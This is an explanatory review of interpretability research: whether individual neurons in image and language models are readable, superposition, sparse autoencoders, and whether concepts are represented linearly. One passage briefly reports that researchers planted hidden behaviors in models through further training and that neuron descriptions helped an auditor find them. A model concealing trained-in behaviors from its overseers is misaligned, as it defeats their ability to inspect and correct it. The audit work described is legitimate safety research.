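Olah and colleagues had concluded that the cat-and-car neuron wasn't detecting a shared shape, because the images they had optimized to activate it showed whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. Cammarata's team disputes this inference. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the training images included so many cats and dogs that the optimization drifted toward whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. The team constrained the optimization to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses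 it. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

The fireboats are the strongest part of this evidence, because a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a jet of water. Still, "V shape" is vague enough to fit many sets of pictures after the fact, and it also has to cover the cat legs that activated the neuron in 2020. The most convincing test would be to show the neuron plain artificial shapes, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors.

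The second example was the car circuit, in which the network seemed to store a car signal among dog neurons for a later layer to separate out. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone reports that his team traced the circuit with AI agents and cut its connections one at a time. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including many dogs and some cars. The signal then continues to both the car and dog circuits.

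If so, each of these neurons has one function, and the circuit isn't an example of superposition. Cammarata adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. This reinterpretation doesn't affect the evidence for superposition from toy models, which didn't rely on InceptionV1.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata offers an alternative explanation for neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one concept and grows offshoots during training, which then grow offshoots of their own. In one of his examples, described by Leiphone, a neuron first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. The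 idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he co-wrote on multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

The two explanations make different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. In superposition, the features best suited to sharing are those that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. In recursive generalization, each new meaning resembles an earlier one. Because people can easily invent a chain of associations between almost any two concepts, a trained neuron's meanings are weak evidence of which explanation is right. The order in which those meanings appeared during training is much better evidence. Cammarata says that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were expanding into adjacent concepts.

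He also tested what happens when a layer has too few neurons. Leiphone reports that he cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which information cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were readable but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition would instead predict 10 neurons that each mix unrelated features.

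This experiment creates the shortage that superposition is supposed to solve, but in a layer where the theory doesn't clearly predict superposition. The toy models used superposition for rare features, whereas curves and circles appear in most photographs. Elhage and colleagues' networks also sometimes merged correlated features when space was short, much as the squeezed layer merged its curve detectors. A late layer with rare features would be a harder test of the theory.

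Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. If the same number of neurons can be readable, a shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

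Leiphone adds that SAE entries responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This breadth depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary and the strength of its sparsity penalty, both of which researchers choose, so Leiphone goes too far in inferring that the features found with SAEs may well be artifacts.

### What counts as "one main job"?

Image models from 2014 don't settle much about today's language models, whose neurons also work differently. In many current models, a neuron $j$ takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

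$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the two readings are 3 and 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if they are 3 and −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a vector fixed after training, so it can push the stream in either of two opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles.

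In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the other 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes neurons look cleaner. A neuron that represents one feature when positive and an unrelated feature when negative counts as two clean poles, even though placing two features in opposite directions on one dimension is the simplest kind of superposition in the toy models. If every neuron worked this way, a layer would hold twice as many features as neurons and still score 100%. This problem doesn't arise if the poles are two ends of one property, like pointed and round shapes, or if a neuron uses only one of them. The 90% estimate doesn't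 distinguish these cases.

The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation, as Cammarata acknowledges in a note. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has several related jobs unless the threshold is high enough to leave only the Titanic. Automated tools can also count too many jobs. One gave the same neuron "unrelated jobs" because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often activated when the next word was likely to be "boat". When Cammarata considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in some small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises readers to treat any such score as a rough guide.

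Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, followed in November 2026 with a more systematic study. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. They named three results that would have counted against neurons as units of analysis: individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, their strongest activations might have nothing in common, or no description might predict when they are active.

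| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Group each neuron's activations by the circuits it takes part in | Most neurons have one group, or one that matters far more than the rest |
| Have a model judge from a description whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Replace the neuron with activations simulated from its description | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
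| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would do well. The last two tests are more demanding. A simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token, and text that sets a new activation record shows that the description works on inputs outside the data it was based on.

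Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range, and that descriptions also work best there. But if a network spread additional features thinly over many neurons, those features would show up as weak activations. The small rise in loss shows that weak activations matter little on average, but they could still matter a great deal for some rare ability.

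The team also changed the test for whether a neuron has one meaning. They grouped activations mainly by what drives the neuron and how later neurons use its output, and treated similarity between the texts as secondary. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand computation, but their neurons passed a different test from the one that neurons failed in 2023. They still found some polysemantic neurons, including one for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes.

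### What a neuron adds to the output

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap put even more emphasis on output in work published by Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it adds the word "John" to the model's output. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

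A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so researchers can interpret the vector directly. Shone and Dunlap did this with a tool called the J-lens and found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. If superposition were common in these neurons, many of the vectors should be mixtures, and later layers would have to cancel the unwanted part. Interpreting the vectors tests the theory more directly than a readable list of inputs does, although the result depends on the accuracy of the lens.

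They also tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable.

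In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons by reading descriptions of them, without training anything on labeled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Trained classifiers may have detected harmful text better because some useful information lies in combinations of neurons, but they also had the advantage of labeled examples.

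The results from 2023 and 2026 can't be read as a single trend, because the models, the tools and the measures all changed.

| Researchers | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that an automated explanation accounts for | About 1.7%, at most |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | A rater's score for the median neuron | 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
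| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons with one group of uses, or one dominant group | Most |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Researchers could find out how much of the change comes from the tools by applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL, or the 2023 methods to Qwen3-32B.

### The replies to Cammarata

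Cammarata's essay spread far beyond the field, and several prominent researchers objected. *MIT Technology Review* collected their reactions in an article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and said the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

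Potts's first point was fair in October, when the evidence on language models consisted of preliminary audits. It is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, have published measurements, though the 90% estimate still comes from those audits.

Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's main claim. If most neurons are readable, researchers have better units to work with, but they still have to find out how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata conceded part of this, saying that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

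Whether the essay should change a reader's overall view depends on what they believed before. Nanda had long distinguished superposition in neurons from superposition in the residual stream. Readers who learned from shorter introductions that superposition makes neurons uninterpretable have more to revise.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to their unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some will. The author also recalls that interpretability began partly as a way to anticipate harmful behavior that nobody had yet seen. Researchers describe neurons using the text they have, and that text may not include the input that triggers a dangerous behavior.

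Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to want confirmation from outside Goodfire, and two other groups have provided some, though neither tested the 90% estimate. Arora, Wu and colleagues had no Goodfire co-authors and published nine months before the essay. Shone and Dunlap's work was done at Anthropic, which had produced the best-known SAEs and so had little to gain from showing that neurons work too.

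### Larger models need more neurons

The most detailed challenge to Goodfire's numbers concerns sparsity, which Tigges and colleagues had measured in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

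Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models (models without experts).

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
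|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would thus involve a few hundred thousand neurons, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand an entire network. Explaining a particular behavior can take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 200 because they studied only the choice between two verbs, while this study required the model to keep nearly all its predictive ability. Some of the increase may come from using a fixed percentage as the limit, which is stricter for a better model. For example, 2.9% of a loss of 3 is 0.087, but 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058.

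The study also suggests that Goodfire's choice of model helped its results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%. inneratom-ai calculated that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all of those neurons are ranked together, 12% must be kept to stay within the same limit.

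Experts may also make neurons look cleaner because the router sorts the tokens first. If a router sends an expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert will look like a number neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata's 90% estimate came from a dense model, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

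None of these counts shows what the neurons mean. All the neurons could be readable in a model that needs 286,000 of them, and unreadable in one that needs only 200. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study in which it will label neurons to test the 90% claim.

### Do readable neurons say anything about the residual stream?

Readable neurons are evidence against superposition in MLP blocks, since the theory predicts that neurons there each take part in several unrelated features. They don't rule it out, because a block could also hold features that exist only as combinations of neurons.

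In the residual stream, however, these findings may support superposition. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression because so many neurons write to it, but this argument leaves open how much of what they write is meaningful. The more neurons turn out to have a clear job of their own, the harder it is to see how the stream could work without superposition.

Neurons could still repeat one another, or add concepts that the model builds from a smaller set of features. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep their meaning across layers could help researchers check this. If the same vector means the same thing in different layers, researchers can compare neurons' output vectors directly and estimate how many separate things they add. This would let them count features in the residual stream without first training an SAE.

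Goodfire doesn't treat neurons as a complete solution. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico* that MLP blocks are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention. For the residual stream, he favored a method for finding small multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions.

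The neuron studies therefore weaken the case for some SAEs more than others. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on MLP neuron activations because they believed the neurons were in superposition, and that reason now looks much weaker. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the discovery of readable neurons gives no reason to doubt superposition there.

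## Are concepts represented linearly?

Researchers have found directions for many concepts in language models, but a few concepts seem to need more than one direction. Whether these exceptions count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and researchers have used the word in several ways.

### Differences, probes and added vectors

The oldest meaning of linear representation comes from word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is about the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". On this view, a concept such as gender is a constant difference between vectors. The usual test is to solve analogies by arithmetic. For "man is to king as woman is to", a program computes king − man + woman and picks the word with the most similar vector.

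The results depend heavily on which analogies researchers choose. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but less than 30% in BATS, a larger one. So constant differences exist for only some relations.

Research on language models added two more meanings of "linear". A concept may count as linear because a linear probe can read it, or because steering with a vector changes it, for instance by switching the model's output from English to French. A concept that is linear in one of these ways isn't obviously linear in the others. Victor Veitch, in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described quickly giving up on the question of whether it was true to work out what it meant.

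### How the three meanings connect

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected the three meanings for the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ that could come next. The probability of a word depends on the dot product of the two:

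$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$

Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$

Now suppose that gender is a constant difference, meaning that "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point in the same direction. Then that direction is also a linear probe, because its dot product with $\lambda(x)$ gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

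The vector that changes only one concept when added to a text's vector is usually different from the probe for that concept. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the male-to-female difference is (1, 0), which is also the probe for gender, and that the English-to-French difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the text's vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of French over English by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves the log-odds of French over English unchanged.

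Park and colleagues found a way to convert between a concept's probe and its steering vector. They defined a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that puts any two concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. Measured this way, the probe and the steering vector coincide. Ordinary angles are arbitrary here, because stretching the word vectors and applying the opposite change to the text vectors would change the angles but none of the model's predictions.

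They then looked for constant differences between word vectors in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. They took 27 concepts, including verb forms, translations and gender, and defined each by a list of word pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the difference between its two words pointed in the same direction as the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The match was much closer than for random word pairs in every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. They could also use these directions to steer the model. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding more of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

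This is good evidence that some concepts are linear in all three senses at once. The evidence that independent concepts are at right angles is weaker. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and others, extends the approach to categories such as mammals. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles for nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for word vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy were also at right angles to sadness, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. The causal inner product spreads the word vectors out evenly, and in thousands of dimensions that makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular. The test with left-out pairs is more reliable because it includes a comparison with random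 pairs.

The theory also covers only the final layer and only concepts that a pair of single words can express, which excludes truthfulness. In earlier layers, additional nonlinear computation separates the state from the output, so a probe and a steering vector need not be related in this way. Yet Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

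Even a single study can use "direction" in more than one sense. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of a well-known study of refusal that used one vector in two ways. The effect of adding the vector to the model's state depends on the vector's length, while the effect of removing the state's component along the vector depends only on the line it spans. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support different claims about what a "refusal direction" is.

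### One-dimensional or additive?

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah separated two claims that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had merged. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

- Composition as addition: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
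- Intensity as scaling: a stronger feature is the same vector made longer.

A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions. For example, its values can form a cone of rays that all start from zero. Moving outward along a ray makes the feature stronger, and moving to another ray changes its meaning, say from Monday to Tuesday.

Olah cared much more about the second claim, that features add and scale. If it is false, "it's back to the drawing board", because it would no longer be clear how to interpret the weights. Researchers can adapt most of their methods if some features merely have several dimensions. The two claims also face different counterexamples.

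### Othello-GPT

The most famous test of linearity initially produced evidence against it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs between black and white. The network received only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

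To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, only slightly better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did very well. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, marking each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfectly accurate.

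| Network | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 73% |
| Untrained | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 75% |
| Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 80% |
| Trained | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98% |
| Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe has trouble reading a disc's color because the color is a product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The color is then $mt$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add its inputs, and when all four combinations are equally common, the product has no correlation with either $m$ or $t$. The probe could still recognize empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board on average. If it guessed the color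 of the rest, it would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured and the 80% that Li and colleagues measured.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the network's state, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, versus 2.72 without the change and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method. Some attention heads attended only to one player's moves, which also suggests that the network computes "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

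### Did Othello-GPT confirm the hypothesis or rescue it?

There is a good case that the episode confirmed the hypothesis. After a linear probe failed, Nanda looked for a different set of linear features, and those features passed a separate test that they could have failed. The assumption was also useful because it led to the discovery quickly. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the first write-up of the result, reports that the core work took about 20 hours.

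But if researchers may redefine the features whenever a probe fails, no result can count against linearity. Nanda and colleagues raised this problem themselves, using the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron would represent distance nonlinearly but squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula, linearly. They concluded that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

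The new labels in Othello were not arbitrary, because they are as simple as the old ones and suit the task better. The rules are the same for both players, and a legal move depends on which discs are the opponent's. Most importantly, changing the features these labels describe inside the network changed its behavior. A linear fit would have meant nothing if Nanda and colleagues had defined a complicated new feature as "whatever the nonlinear probe outputs".

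The episode therefore supports the weak form of linearity. It provides little evidence about the strong form, because nobody had specified in advance which features the network should have. Lee and colleagues propose to fix this by requiring each claim to name a model, a place in the model, a feature, a set of inputs and an acceptable error. They also want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. The choice of inputs matters because "black" and "mine" are the same label on positions where Black is about to move, so a linear probe for color would work on those positions.

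Later work has focused on whether other models learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them did.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into independent features or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could split into two independent features, and a set of dog breeds could split into several mutually exclusive ones.

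Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can't reconstruct a circle sparsely from two entries, because both would have to be active most of the time, so it tends to learn many similar entries that point around the circle. The researchers therefore grouped entries with similar directions and scored each group for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years of the 20th century 15th, and the one for months 28th. Each formed a circle in calendar order.

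A circle needs two dimensions because one direction can't distinguish all its points. If the seven days are evenly spaced, 51 degrees apart, the readings along Monday's direction are:

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

This direction identifies Monday but doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The relation "one day later" also isn't linear in the oldest sense of the term, because no constant difference takes every day to the next. On the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday.

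Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them problems like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then moved the model's state at one token to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of that state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about what guessing among seven days would give, so finding a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model computes with it.

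The paper's title is more precise than many summaries of it. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. They reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, and still treat the model's state as a sum of sparse features.

### A ring or seven spokes?

If the circle is one continuous feature, the points between the days should also be meaningful. Olah suggested in 2024 that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation toward the previous day and "very late" toward the next.

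Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average states for the seven days and moved the model's state around it at a constant speed. When they did this in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day's average state but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly.

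They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the ring. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days, almost all the variation due to time lay outside the plane of the ring. The time of day shifted the representation along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while steering along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. States from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

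When a sentence left it unclear which day was meant, the model's state mostly moved along the line between the center of the circle and a day, rather than toward another day. This is what one would expect if a concept's intensity sets the length of its vector, and less certainty about Monday means a shorter Monday vector.

The days of the week, the standard example of a multidimensional feature, now look more like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, much as five features share a pentagon in the toy models. That makes them a weaker counterexample to one-dimensionality than they seemed in 2024. They are still a counterexample because they lie in calendar order, and the experiments on day arithmetic suggest that some models use this order. Gupta and colleagues cite recent work showing that statistical patterns in the data can produce this kind of geometry, which would explain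 the order even in models that don't compute with it.

The same question applies to many of the curved features, or feature manifolds, that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026, such as spirals for numbers and for the periodic table, and curved representations of belief states. In most cases, researchers had a limited set of points and drew a curve through them, so the shape between the points was interpolated. If the points in between turn out to be meaningful, the feature is not one-dimensional. It can still satisfy addition, and it satisfies scaling if no two values lie on the same ray from the origin, because otherwise lengthening the vector would change one value into another.

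### Onions in small recurrent networks

A counterexample to mathematical linearity comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorize a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, encoded position by magnitude, with a different scale for each position. Csordás and colleagues had expected each position to have its own set of directions.

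Decimal notation is a rough analogy. The number 0.372 stores three digits in order, each at a tenth of the scale of the one before. To read the second digit, one must find the first and subtract it. Csordás and colleagues compare their networks' representations to an onion because any direction cuts across several layers.

Multiplying a digit's contribution by ten moves the digit to another position instead of making it stronger, which violates the assumption that scaling a representation changes its intensity. A linear probe also can't isolate a single position. This is therefore a much more fundamental exception than the weekday circle, and it disproves the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general.

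The onion result may not extend to language models. The larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, learned separate directions for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found these compatible with onion-like mechanisms too. Reading features linearly takes many more dimensions than reading them nonlinearly, so a nonlinear code benefits a small network more. Transformers have far wider states and can attend to earlier tokens, which reduces the need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

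| Case | What it breaks | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole relation in LLaMA-2 | A constant difference for this relation | Other relations |
| Black and white in Othello-GPT | A linear probe for these labels | Linearity for "mine" and "yours" |
| Weekday circle | A constant step to the next day and, if the circle is one feature, one-dimensionality | Addition, scaling and a direction for each day |
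| Spirals and other manifolds | One-dimensionality, if the points in between have meaning | Addition, and scaling for some shapes |
| Onions in small recurrent networks | Scaling and linear probes | Linearity in larger networks |

Language models may also have knowledge that no one has found in linear form. Lee and colleagues describe attempts to predict a model's vector for the answer from its vector for the subject, using one linear map per relation. This worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although models know both well. The linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data.

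### Does the architecture force linearity?

Some researchers have argued that transformers must represent concepts linearly because of how they are built. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the parts that read the residual stream through a linear map (the output layer and the path by which attention copies information between tokens). If such a part reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state $h$ with a fixed vector $w$, any two texts with the same value of the feature must give the same $w \cdot h$, so their states can differ only at right angles to $w$. The information about the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

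The proof is sound but achieves less than the title suggests. Saurez and colleagues define the features it covers as ones that a linear map can decode, so the theorem assumes most of what one would want it to prove. The important claim is that everything a transformer uses passes through such a map. But they exclude features that work through nonlinear gating, for instance when attention selects tokens. MLP blocks are another gap, because a few neurons could compute a disc's color from "mine" and whose turn it is. A network could therefore use color even if the layer before those neurons has no direction for it.

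Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe reading the same states as that network reached only about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in some runs, where the model happened to arrange the numbers in circles. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always make the answer linearly readable when the output layer can read nonlinear representations. With the usual linear output layer, any model that succeeded would have a linearly readable answer, because that layer is itself a linear probe.

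Another explanation is that training favors linear representations. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simplified model of language that next-word prediction and the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find together have this effect. The two explanations are compatible, but both are strongest for the final layer. A middle layer's output is used only by later layers, which contain thousands of nonlinear neurons and so could use concepts that aren't represented linearly.

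### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why it is hard to address uncertainty about linearity by allowing nonlinear representations as well. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's state to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would. In most studies this map is linear.

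Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map from a network's states to an algorithm's can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Intuitively, a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself by sorting each state into whatever category the algorithm needs. A match then can't show which networks actually implement the algorithm. Researchers could limit the map's complexity, but once they give up linearity, they have no principled way to choose the limit.

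This is a reason to restrict the map, but it isn't evidence that networks are linear. Linear maps are the simplest restriction, and finding one that fits is informative because most algorithms won't fit. But a researcher who tries only linear maps will find only linear features, and can't say what any nonlinear ones would have looked like.

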